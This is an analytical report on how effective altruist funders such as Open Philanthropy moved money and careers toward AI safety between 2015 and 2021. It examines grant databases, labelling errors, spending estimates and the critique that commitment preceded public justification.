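# Measuring the shift of effective altruist money and careers toward AI safety, 2015 to 2021

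## Effective altruism, AI safety and the charge that commitment came first

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and tries to act on them. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea, and its followers act on it mostly through donations and career choices. Between 2015 and 2021 the movement shifted money, career advice and people toward AI safety, which is technical or governance work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics inside the movement argued that it had made this commitment before the published arguments justified it. Part of that dispute is about philosophy and forecasting, but grant records, career rankings, job data and surveys can help with the part about dates and amounts.

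### Causes and how the movement chooses them

Ordinary advice about charity compares organisations that work on the same problem, but effective altruists also compare the problems themselves, which they call cause areas. Examples are global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, they typically look for problems that are large, neglected and tractable (extra effort would make real progress). Neglect matters because a dollar should achieve more in a field with little funding than in one that already has a lot. American pet shelters, for example, receive around $5 billion a year and advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million, although about 1,400 animals pass through the country's factory farms for every one that passes through a shelter.

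*Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, July 2013) listed poverty reduction, animal suffering, the far future and "meta" work, such as research on how to choose among the other three. Another post from the movement, *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do?*, classifies causes more simply, by who benefits (people alive now, animals, or beings who do not yet exist), and treats meta work as a way of serving any of these groups. AI safety developed as a far-future cause. It is usually associated with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent every later generation from existing, so on this view even a small reduction in the risk could be very valuable.

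However, someone who cares only about people now alive can still fear an AI catastrophe this century, and a longtermist can decline to work on AI. For example, *Four focus areas of effective altruism* lists Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, among those who had argued that nearer-term goals, such as reducing poverty, might do more for the far future than direct attempts to shape it.

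### The organisations

Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder in this period. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces it to 2011, when Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz were launching a foundation, Good Ventures, and asked GiveWell for guidance. With GiveWell, they began GiveWell Labs, a project to investigate any cause that looked unusually promising. The project started to look beyond global health in 2013, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated fully from GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The 2014 name is relevant to the charge because "open" stood partly for a commitment to share the funder's reasoning with the public.

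80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of working hours in a career, is the movement's main career-advice organisation. It publishes a ranking of world problems, coaches individuals, and runs a podcast and a job board. In its early years it was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which, according to *What is effective altruism?*, also housed two groups that encouraged people to give to charities fighting global poverty, and one on animal welfare. The Centre also does much of the movement's community building.

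The other two organisations are older than the movement. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They first meant to create a "friendly" self-improving AI, but the mission later became reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. MIRI also ran Less Wrong, a group blog and forum where much of the movement's discussion was taking place by 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, dates from 2005.

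These organisations formed their views in contact with one another. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the write-up of its first AI safety grant, lists personal ties between them. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 post on focus areas, had moved from running MIRI to an analyst's job at GiveWell. His successor at MIRI shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Agreement among people this close is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. They could also easily share arguments in conversation without writing them down, so written records may not show what the movement knew and when.

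At the end of 2014 AI safety was a tiny field. A few small organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, had recently joined MIRI and FHI in working on it. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn had been the key early funders. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, was the fullest argument in print that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when Coefficient Giving began funding the field, and that the grants felt "highly speculative". Effective altruism, meanwhile, was known mainly for global health. An early *EA Handbook*, introduced by the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, featured seven organisations, only one of which, MIRI, worked on AI.

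### The charge

Complaints about AI's place in the movement began almost at once. In August 2015, after attending an effective altruism conference in California, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that the movement had begun with global poverty and was drifting toward AI. According to a summary in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he blamed the dominance of white men from the technology industry. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that members focused on AI were a minority, and that asking which problem to work on had always been half of the project.

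The charge here is that the movement committed resources to AI safety before there were detailed public arguments for doing so. This is separate from the quarrel over which cause deserved the money.

The best-known source of the charge is Ben Garfinkel, a supporter of the field. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at the movement's London conference, he said that the published case for prioritising AI was not decisive. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reported his view that those arguments had received too little scrutiny given the investment based on them. His criticism is milder than the charge stated above, since he granted that a book and some essays existed but faulted their rigour and the shortage of serious critics. The stronger version is still worth testing because dates alone could refute it.

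The charge that commitment came first depends on how "commitment" and "written justification" are defined. A commitment is an act of prioritising AI safety that is dated, public or involves a sacrifice, such as a large grant, a top ranking or a change of career. A written justification is a public text that sets out the argument in enough detail for a critic to examine each step. Both definitions are open to dispute, and some cases are borderline. In April 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI risk would be a major priority for the year, and left the fuller case for future posts. Taken alone, the announcement suggests that commitment came before justification, but Open Philanthropy had already published a write-up of the problem, and *Superintelligence* had been available since 2014. Whether those texts count as written justifications depends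 on how much detail one demands and on what the argument has to establish.

### What would follow if the charge were true

If the charge were true, it would matter first by the movement's own standards. Effective altruists ask others to give according to evidence and reasons, and their largest funder had promised to show its reasoning. Outsiders cannot correct an argument they have not seen. Garfinkel pointed out that events provide little correction either, because anyone trying to influence the very long-run future will wait a long time to learn how well they did. A community could therefore keep a cause because its members find it interesting or have friends working on it, and supply reasons as needed. Garfinkel calls the warning sign justification drift, in which interest stays constant while the stated reasons change.

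Money and careers that go to AI safety are not available for work on malaria or farm animals. Karnofsky acknowledged a similar tradeoff within Open Philanthropy. He said that putting himself and Beckstead to work on AI in 2016 would reduce its capacity for cause selection, the work of comparing one problem with another, and he accepted that reduction for a year.

AI safety may soon receive far more money than it did between 2015 and 2021. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors in the movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening one for transformative AI, betting that a great deal of money will soon arrive. How the same community made decisions when less money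 was involved is at least some evidence of how it will make them now.

None of this would show the arguments to be wrong, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on when it was published. People may also have had good reasons that they never wrote up; Garfinkel found that many who worked on AI safety gave him reasons different from the published ones. And a funder facing a neglected problem may have to pay for research to find out how serious the problem is. Open Philanthropy argued roughly this in 2015, when it said it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter and that it wanted to back a range of them. That is a fair defence of a small exploratory grant, but it gets weaker as the grants grow and people rearrange their careers. Despite his doubts, Garfinkel put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas" one might work in.

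Berger writes that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people who expected fast progress have since predicted better than he did. This supports his colleagues' forecasts, but it does not show whether they had given the public adequate reasons in 2015 or 2016.

### Distinctions that change the answer

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described AI as a small part of the movement's grants but a prominent part of its career advice. These descriptions are consistent, because how far the movement shifted depends on what one measures.

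A funder that doubles its AI grants while tripling everything else spends more on AI but gives it a smaller share of its total funding. Open Philanthropy's total giving grew a great deal over these years, so an increase in its AI funding does not by itself show that its priorities changed.

A grant can be counted in full in the year the funder awards it, or spread across the years in which it pays for work. For example, $6 million of Elon Musk's 2015 donation to the Future of Life Institute went to a first round of research grants, on condition that the institute pay it out evenly over three years. A table of awards would list $6 million in 2015, while a table of spending would list $2 million in each of three years. Awards are better for identifying when a funder decided to give, and spending is better for estimating how much work was under way.

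80,000 Hours can put AI risk at the top of its list without any reader changing jobs, so its advice doesn't measure behaviour. Changes in career plans fall somewhere between the two. Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017), a comic report from one of the movement's conferences, mentions 80,000 Hours' own count of 188 people it had persuaded to change their career plans by April 2015. That count covers all causes and records plans rather than job changes.

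Members' stated preferences can differ from their actions. Someone can name AI as the top cause in a survey and still give to malaria charities. Surveys also count people equally, regardless of how much money they can give. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* counted each of 813 self-identified members once, but Tuna and Moskovitz could move more money from their shared fortune than a large part of that sample combined.

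The last distinction is between risk arguments and priority arguments. A risk argument concludes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance because a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal and its designers cannot stop it. A priority argument concludes that the next dollar or worker does more good in AI safety than in other causes, for instance that $5,500 does more good there than if spent on bednets, where GiveWell estimates it saves a child's life. A priority argument needs a risk argument (or some other reason to think AI important), an estimate of how much difference extra effort makes, and a comparison with other causes. Garfinkel observed that steam engines and electricity changed the world, yet it is hard to say what anyone could have done early on to make the long-run result better. When a critic asks for a priority argument and a defender points to a risk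 argument, both can be right about when the argument they mean first appeared.

### Why 2015 to 2021

The period starts in 2015 because Open Philanthropy began its work on AI safety that year. In March it named AI as a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks, and in August it made its first longtermist grant. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records the grant as $1,186,000, to fund good proposals that Musk's money would not cover. By September, Karnofsky (2015) was reporting in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that the field was changing fast and might need a full-time specialist. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still dates its AI safety work from 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

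The period ends in 2021 because the FTX Future Fund, a second very large donor, began funding AI safety in 2022 and collapsed that November. Its money came from the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which failed at the same time. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* describes the fund as a large funder of work on AI risks whose failure left a sizable gap. Totals that include 2022 would reflect what happened to one company as much as any judgement about causes. ChatGPT was also released at the end of that year, and the public then heard about AI risk from many people with no connection to effective altruism.

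Starting in 2015 leaves out earlier commitments to AI safety. MIRI had by then existed for fifteen years and FHI for ten, with donors and staff who had committed themselves to the problem before *Superintelligence* appeared. Anyone who counts them as part of the effective altruism movement, and not as a separate community that the movement later joined, will date the first commitment much earlier and will have to look for its justification in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's early papers.

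## What funders awarded, from the grant records

Open Philanthropy publishes a database listing the recipient, amount, month and subject label of each of its grants. The label for AI safety, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", covers both technical research and governance. Open Philanthropy was the largest effective altruist funder of the field between 2015 and 2021, so its database is the best single record of when the movement committed money and how much, though it records awards rather than spending.

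### The large awards

Open Philanthropy made one AI grant in 2015, giving the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 to add to Elon Musk's gift. The institute had asked researchers for proposals and received nearly 300. Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the first round with help from Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), and Open Philanthropy concluded that Musk's $6 million would not cover all the good proposals. Around May it told the institute to expect at least $1 million, but the grant is dated August in the database. Award dates can therefore trail decisions by months, which matters when comparing them with the dates of published arguments.

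In August 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This was its biggest AI grant up to then, according to the press report *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Seven months later it awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and got a seat on OpenAI's board.

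The largest award of the period went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers, mostly about AI. CSET opened in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It received another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August.

MIRI's grants started smaller, with $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) records an October 2017 award of $3,750,000 over three years. MIRI then received more than $2 million in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. CHAI's renewal, also for five years, was $11,955,246, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates it to January 2021.

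| Year of award | Large AI awards by Open Philanthropy ($ million) | Combined | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| 2016 | CHAI 5.6 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| 2017 | OpenAI 30.0, MIRI 3.8 | 33.8 | 13.1 |
| 2018 | None above 3 | 0 | 29.6 |
| 2019 | CSET 55.0 | 55.0 | 20.9 |
| 2020 | MIRI 7.7 | 7.7 | 43.7 |
| 2021 | CSET 38.9 and 8.0, CHAI 12.0, Redwood Research 9.4 | 68.3 | – |

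The table lists the only AI grant from 2015 and, for later years, awards above $3 million. It omits smaller grants, so each combined figure is a minimum for its year. The three-year average covers the year itself and the years before and after it.

Most grants were far smaller. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists three AI awards in September 2021, for $78,000, $101,187 and $210,552. Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students, awarding $2,325,000 to the 2019 class, $2,300,000 to the 2020 class and $1,000,000 to the 2021 class.

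The jumps in the table mostly reflect the timing of multi-year grants. Awards fell sharply in 2020, when CSET was in the second year of its first grant and CHAI was in the last full year of its own, so neither needed a new award. The number of grants doesn't track the amount awarded either. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Only two date from 2019, the year of the $55 million award, and seventeen date from 2020.

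According to the same post, annual spending on governance depended on how much free time staff had and "especially on which opportunities happen to be available". Spending may therefore have peaked in a given year because someone credible wanted to found a think tank, rather than because the funder had become more worried about AI.

The three-year average only partly smooths the series. It ends about three times as high as it starts, but falls between 2018 and 2019 because the window around 2018 includes both the OpenAI grant and CSET's first grant. A longer window would smooth the series more, but with only seven years of data it would leave almost no averages to compare.

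The upward trend also depends heavily on one recipient, CSET. A straight line fitted to the combined figures rises by about $8.1 million a year with CSET and about $1.1 million without it. Whether large awards for AI safety kept growing after 2017 therefore depends on whether CSET's work counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy estimated that more than 90 percent of the 2019 grant supported AI governance. But it counted work on immediate policy questions as governance if it thought the work could improve the long-run outcome, whether or not the grantee cared about that outcome. Someone who counts only work meant to prevent a catastrophe would leave out much of what CSET does.

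The OpenAI grant raises a similar problem. It supported a laboratory that was building advanced AI as well as studying its safety, and the database doesn't divide the money between the two. Open Philanthropy made all of these awards to reduce AI risk, so they still count as its commitments to that goal, but they are much less reliable as measures of how much safety work the money bought.

### What a line through seven years can establish

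In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (July 2022), Vasco Grilo converted the 107 grants labelled AI on the funder's website to 2020 dollars and added them up by year. A line fitted to the totals for the complete years, 2015 to 2021, rises by $9.34 million a year, with a standard error of $4.88 million and a p-value of 0.114. The line accounts for 42 percent of the variation between years (R² = 0.42).

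Grilo's p-value means that if there were no underlying trend, and the scatter between years were random, a slope at least this steep in either direction would turn up about 11 percent of the time. It isn't the probability that there was no trend, so Grilo was wrong to read it as 90 percent confidence that the annual amount had grown. The 95 percent confidence interval around Grilo's estimate runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million a year.

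This is weak evidence of a trend, but the test had little power to detect one. With seven data points and this much scatter, the slope would have had to exceed about $12.5 million a year to be significant at the 5 percent level. If Open Philanthropy's AI giving had really been growing by $9 million a year, a test like this would miss the increase more than half the time.

The database lists the grants that Open Philanthropy published, not a random sample of them, so we don't need a significance test to see that it awarded more for AI in 2021 than in 2015, at least $68 million compared with $1.2 million. But seven annual totals are too few to show whether funding grew steadily or stepped up in 2017 and was then followed by irregular large grants. The difference matters for the charge that commitment came first, because a step in 2017 would put the decisive commitment years earlier than a gradual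 rise would.

The sizes of the grants also make yearly totals hard to interpret. Grilo tested whether the sizes followed a normal distribution. They clearly did not (p = 3 × 10⁻²⁰), but their logarithms could have (p = 0.3). In a distribution like that, a few grants are many times larger than the typical one, so a year's total depends mostly on whether it includes one of those very large grants. Grilo also looked for a change in the size of individual grants and found a fall of $0.26 million a year with a p-value of 0.54, which is no evidence of change.

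Grilo extended the trend line to $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030, allowing for inflation of 1.75 percent a year. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected $70.4 million and $125 million for those years. The line fits the data too loosely for much trust in the extrapolation, but the two projections can be used to reconstruct it. It rises from about $3 million in 2015 to about $59 million in 2021, in 2020 dollars, which implies a total of roughly $216 million over the seven years. The ten awards in the table make up about four-fifths of that total, and OpenAI and CSET alone received about three-fifths of it.

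### How the labels hid most of the AI money

In August 2022, a few weeks after that analysis, Grilo published *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy* (2022), which covers every subject in the database. In its regressions, AI grants rose by only $3.07 million a year, compared with $8.13 million for farm animal welfare, $7.59 million for criminal justice reform, and $57.5 million for all grants together. Taken alone, these results suggest that AI played a minor part in the funder's growth.

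Inflation can't explain the gap between $9.34 million and $3.07 million. The August analysis used August 2022 prices, which were about 14 percent above those of 2020, so adjusting for inflation would raise the $9.34 million to about $10.7 million.

Grilo's July and August analyses differ because the first used the labels on Open Philanthropy's website and the second used those in its downloadable grants file. Grilo had already noticed the mismatch in July, and mentioned in a footnote that only three grants in the file carried the AI label. Comments on Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of grants by the movement's main funders, explain why the labels differ. Open Philanthropy nests some of its labels, so an AI grant can also carry the broader label "Longtermism", but the file keeps only one label per grant. An AI grant of more than $13 million from March 2022 appears there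 only as "Longtermism". In Grilo's August table, "Longtermism" rises by $8.85 million a year, more than any other subject.

The R² for AI in that table is 0.375, which is the value a regression gives when a subject has no money in the first six of the seven years and some in the last. If the years are numbered from −3 to 3 and the last year's amount is *a*, the slope is 3*a*/28 and R² is (3*a*)² ÷ (28 × 6*a*²/7), which equals 9/24, or 0.375, whatever the value of *a*. Two other subjects in the table, global aid policy and one of the labels for community growth, have exactly the same R². The $3.07 million is therefore almost certainly the result of about $28.6 million of 2021 grants keeping the AI label while every earlier AI grant lost it, rather than a trend.

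The July figure is therefore the one to use. Using it, AI would account for nearly a fifth of the growth in Open Philanthropy's giving in August 2022 prices, compared with the roughly one-twentieth that the downloaded labels suggest.

One reader of Maule's tally made the same mistake when using the downloaded file to compare funders in 2022. The file showed $20 million for AI from the FTX Future Fund and only $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy. The reader had begun to attribute the difference to the Future Fund's willingness to experiment and decide quickly when another commenter pointed out the missing labels.

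Even the correct labels involve judgment. Open Philanthropy filed its five grants to the Future of Life Institute after 2015, which totaled only $726,000, under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although the institute still worked on AI. But it filed all of a $1,995,425 grant under AI in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), although that institute also studied other threats. Good Ventures lists a grant for a Berkeley course by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, under "Forecasting". Open Philanthropy's list of governance grants includes three to 80,000 Hours, because it considered part of that group's career advice to serve AI governance.

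Open Philanthropy called its estimates of these fractions "just guesses". The misfiled grants are too small to eliminate the rise from 2015 to 2021, but because of them the records are not precise enough to support totals to the nearest million.

### Money from other donors

Musk's 2015 gift was $10 million, more than Open Philanthropy's large AI grants in 2015 and 2016 combined. The first round of regrants from the gift, with money added by Open Philanthropy, paid for 37 projects. Some were close to the movement's concerns, including work on teaching AI systems what people prefer and a MIRI project on superintelligence. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI or human control of autonomous weapons.

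One way to classify such money is by whether people in the effective altruism movement decided where it went. By that test, Musk's gift mostly doesn't count as effective altruist money, because Musk chose the institute and a panel of reviewers chose the projects, although Open Philanthropy's staff attended the panel's meeting. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 does count. The distinction matters for dating the shift toward AI safety, because in 2015 the movement's main funder was adding to an effort that Musk had already financed.

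The Long-Term Future Fund clearly counts as effective altruist money, since its managers come from the movement. Its *May 2021* (2021) report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795 over about five months, compared with $1.4 million in all of 2020. The managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. About half of the fund's money over the years has gone to AI safety, typically in grants of around $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's typical AI grant. Such a grant can fund one person to study or do research for some months, so the fund matters more to the shift in careers than to total funding.

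Since 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the early funders of AI safety. It has backed many of the same organisations as the movement's other funders, so a broad count of effective altruist money should include it. But its grants are poor evidence that the movement shifted, since Tallinn had committed to AI safety years earlier.

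In 2021, rising cryptocurrency prices brought in donors independent of these funders. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, about twice Open Philanthropy's largest award to it, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it about $4 million. Buterin also gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million, about three times what Open Philanthropy awarded under its AI label from 2015 to 2021.

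Adding Buterin's $665 million gift to the 2021 total would obscure everything else in the series. The institute that received it also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and would take years to spend the money. Buterin had some sympathy with effective altruism, but no effective altruist funder decided where the money would go. It makes more sense to report the gift separately, as money available to the field, than to treat it as a decision by the movement. The same applies to the anonymous gift, since nobody can tell whether the donor was an effective altruist.

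Without those gifts, Open Philanthropy's awards determine how the series changes from year to year under both the narrow and broad definitions. The Long-Term Future Fund's whole budget for 2021, even at the top of its expected range, would have been about an eighth of the Open Philanthropy awards in the table for that year.

### How the same dollar appears twice

Funders often give to other funders, so adding up their grants can count the same money twice. In its May 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that it had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. If the application succeeded, that money would appear in both funds' totals, first as a grant to the Long-Term Future Fund and again as grants to researchers. Open Philanthropy has also supplied a large part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money.

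The Future of Life Institute, which was regranting Musk's money, was among the other supporters of CHAI when the centre launched. Adding up Musk's gift, the institute's grants and the centre's income would therefore count some of the same dollars three times. The same payment can also appear in two databases. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list the $11,955,246 grant to CHAI, because Good Ventures supplied the money and Open Philanthropy recommended it.

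Anyone who combines funders' records has to choose where to count money that appears in more than one of them. Maule left Open Philanthropy's money out of GiveWell's figures. Jacco Rubens, who updated the tally in *Historical EA funding data* (2025), removed the duplicates from Open Philanthropy's figures instead. Either method can give a sound grand total, but the totals for each funder will differ. Rubens also noted that it is easy to remove too much. If Open Philanthropy supplied only part of a grant, deleting the whole grant leaves out the other donors' money.

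Counting money when the original donor gives it away, and ignoring later transfers, is the better way to measure the movement's commitment. The last transfer is more useful for measuring how much work took place. The two totals will differ in any year when an intermediary holds money back.

### What the newer databases add

In February 2026, Brian Foerster launched a website that combines the published grants of the movement's major funders, and announced it in *EA Grants Database* (2026). Researchers no longer have to assemble these records by hand, and can much more easily search several funders at once or check a quoted figure. A script refreshes the data in seconds.

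Foerster designed the site to rely entirely on data that funders already publish, so it can be no more accurate or complete than that data. Within a few days of the launch, users found that some of the smallest "grants" were errors in reading the source files, and that the site's records of Coefficient Giving's grants stopped in September. Foerster corrected both. Combining the records does not by itself settle how each grant should be labeled, so a search by cause depends on the labels the funders chose.

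Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, runs a similar site called Trace with wider coverage. It draws on tax filings, recipients' disclosures and a list of Tallinn's donations, so it can include gifts that the large funders' databases omit. Trace is less reliable, though, because an AI system assigned most of its cause labels and Manifund enters its own best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. It is useful for finding a grant from 2015 to 2021, but the recipient's or funder's own page is a better source for confirming it.

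Some money never appears in these databases. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report mentions two grants, totaling $120,000, that the fund had passed to private funders. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind paid safety researchers from their own budgets, and universities and governments funded related research. Most of this corporate, university and government spending was not effective altruist money, but leaving it out makes the movement's share of the field's funding look larger than it was.

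Published records can also change. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of CHAI's 2021 grant in April 2024, so a copy of the database from 2022 may not match today's. Late publication affects the records for 2015 to 2021 less than those for recent years. A reader of Rubens's update suggested that the database might be missing as much as half of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2025 to reduce global catastrophic risks.

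Another reader objected to starting from funders, because these tallies omit the many donors who support charities the movement favours but would never call themselves effective altruists. Starting from the charities' accounts would include them. Someone who had already looked into this replied that the accounts were much harder to obtain than expected.

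## What was spent, and AI safety's share of the movement's money

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an AI Impacts post that first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, Sebastian Farquhar estimated what the whole field spent, whereas grant records show what funders awarded. He put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. On these figures, spending grew by 87 percent in 2015, doubled in 2016, and was forecast to grow by 60 percent in 2017.

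### How Farquhar measured spending

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from machine superintelligence. For organisations that also did other work, he estimated the AI portion of the budget from their mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy, and he left out mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software because he couldn't easily tell which of it was relevant. His definition is narrower than the one behind Open Philanthropy's AI label.

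Companies did not publish budgets for their safety teams, so Farquhar talked to researchers inside and outside the companies and estimated how much time company staff spent on safety. He assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He called these estimates very rough. For DeepMind in 2016, they came to $1 million, or a little over three full-time researchers.

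Farquhar also assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later, since universities usually take several months to pass a grant on to the people doing the work. The first round was worth about $7.2 million, including Open Philanthropy's contribution. If he had put all of it in 2015, when the institute awarded it, his totals would have been about $10.3 million for 2015 and $4.2 million for 2016, a sharp fall instead of the doubling in his series.

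### Who paid for the early growth

The field's spending almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2016. Farquhar's budgets, in millions of dollars, locate the increase:

| Where the work took place | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI, apart from its strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Strategic AI Research Centre, run by FHI | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
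| Other projects funded through the Future of Life Institute | 0 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The 2016 items add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.

Open Philanthropy contributed almost nothing to the growth in 2015. MIRI and the companies accounted for $1.4 million of that year's $1.53 million increase, and Open Philanthropy did not fund MIRI until 2016. The rest went to the new strategy centre, which the Future of Life Institute supported mostly with Elon Musk's money.

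Spending rose by $4.8 million between 2014 and 2016. About two-thirds of the increase passed through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had supplied about a sixth of the institute's first round. Even if we credit Open Philanthropy with a sixth of what was spent from that round in 2016, its entire $500,000 grant to MIRI, and all of the "everything else" row, it accounts for only about $1 million of the increase. So nearly four-fifths of the early growth, at least, came from other sources.

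Some of MIRI's donors were presumably effective altruists, since it was among the charities that effective altruists recommended to one another. But the movement's largest funder was joining a field that was already growing quickly with money from other donors, so the early rise in spending is a poor measure of the movement's own commitment.

Some of the growth in spending also came from a higher cost per researcher. Farquhar noted that, in his model, someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, and several key researchers had made such moves. The company teams account for a third of the increase in spending between 2014 and 2016, so the amount of research probably grew more slowly than spending.

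The 2017 forecast is the weakest number in the series. Farquhar called it a very loose guess and had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. It includes an assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. He had counted only about $40,000 for the center in 2016, although it had spent $920,000 in 2015. Without the center, forecast growth for 2017 falls from 60 percent to about 46 percent. He was also writing in February, a month before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which was worth $10 million a year for three years. Much of that money may have paid for things other than safety, but its size suggests how quickly one funder could now exceed everything Farquhar had counted.

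Later estimates of spending are much less detailed. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funders updated in January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. The bottom of that range is below Farquhar's forecast for 2017.

### A tenth of the money in 2019

The usual source for AI's share of the movement's total giving is *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, written for 80,000 Hours by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. He estimated that the movement gave $416 million in 2019, of which about $40 million (10 percent) went to potential risks from AI. Global health received $185 million (44 percent), farm animal welfare $55 million (13 percent) and biosecurity $41 million (10 percent). Todd concluded that it wasn't fair to describe effective altruism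 as dominated by AI.

The estimate is only partly about 2019, because Todd averaged the grants in Open Philanthropy's database over 2017 to 2019 to smooth out the multi-year ones. This gave about $260 million a year. He then added $80 million that other donors had given to charities recommended by GiveWell, and $20 million more because GiveWell believed its own figure was too low. He mostly guessed the rest, including $30 million from other donors to longtermist and "meta" causes, which he divided among those causes by impression. He made the estimates in early 2020, did not check them with the donors, and asked readers to treat them as extremely rough.

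In a companion post for 80,000 Hours, Todd made a rougher estimate for 2015, guessing that the movement gave about $160 million that year. Farquhar's $3.28 million would be 2 percent of that, and the true share was probably lower, since his figure includes company budgets and donors with no tie to effective altruism. The comparison is loose because Farquhar counted money in the year the work was done, while Todd mostly counted it in the year it was awarded. Even so, a rise from 2 percent or less to about 10 percent in four years shows a change in priorities, not just growth in the movement's giving. Total giving rose 2.6-fold over the same period, while AI funding rose at least twelvefold.

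### Why Garfinkel's figure was half of Todd's

In his London talk in late 2018, Garfinkel said that only about 5 percent of Open Philanthropy's grants targeted risks from AI. He did not say which years the figure covered. The gap between his figure and Todd's 10 percent is largely due to one grant, though Todd's figure also covers more donors.

Good Ventures dates the $55 million award for CSET, the Georgetown think tank, to January 2019, a few months after Garfinkel spoke. The award falls within Todd's three-year window. Open Philanthropy's AI awards above $3 million came to $88.8 million between 2017 and 2019, or $29.6 million a year, 11 percent of the roughly $260 million it gave annually. Excluding the CSET grant from both totals, AI's share was $11.3 million of about $242 million a year, or 4.7 percent. Including smaller AI grants would raise both percentages a little. Garfinkel's figure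 therefore reasonably described the grants on record when he gave it, but it was out of date within months.

Even the year of that grant is debatable. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* listed it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was giving $200 million to $300 million a year by then, so this grant alone would make up 18 to 28 percent of its 2018 giving. By award date, however, no AI grant in 2018 exceeded $3 million.

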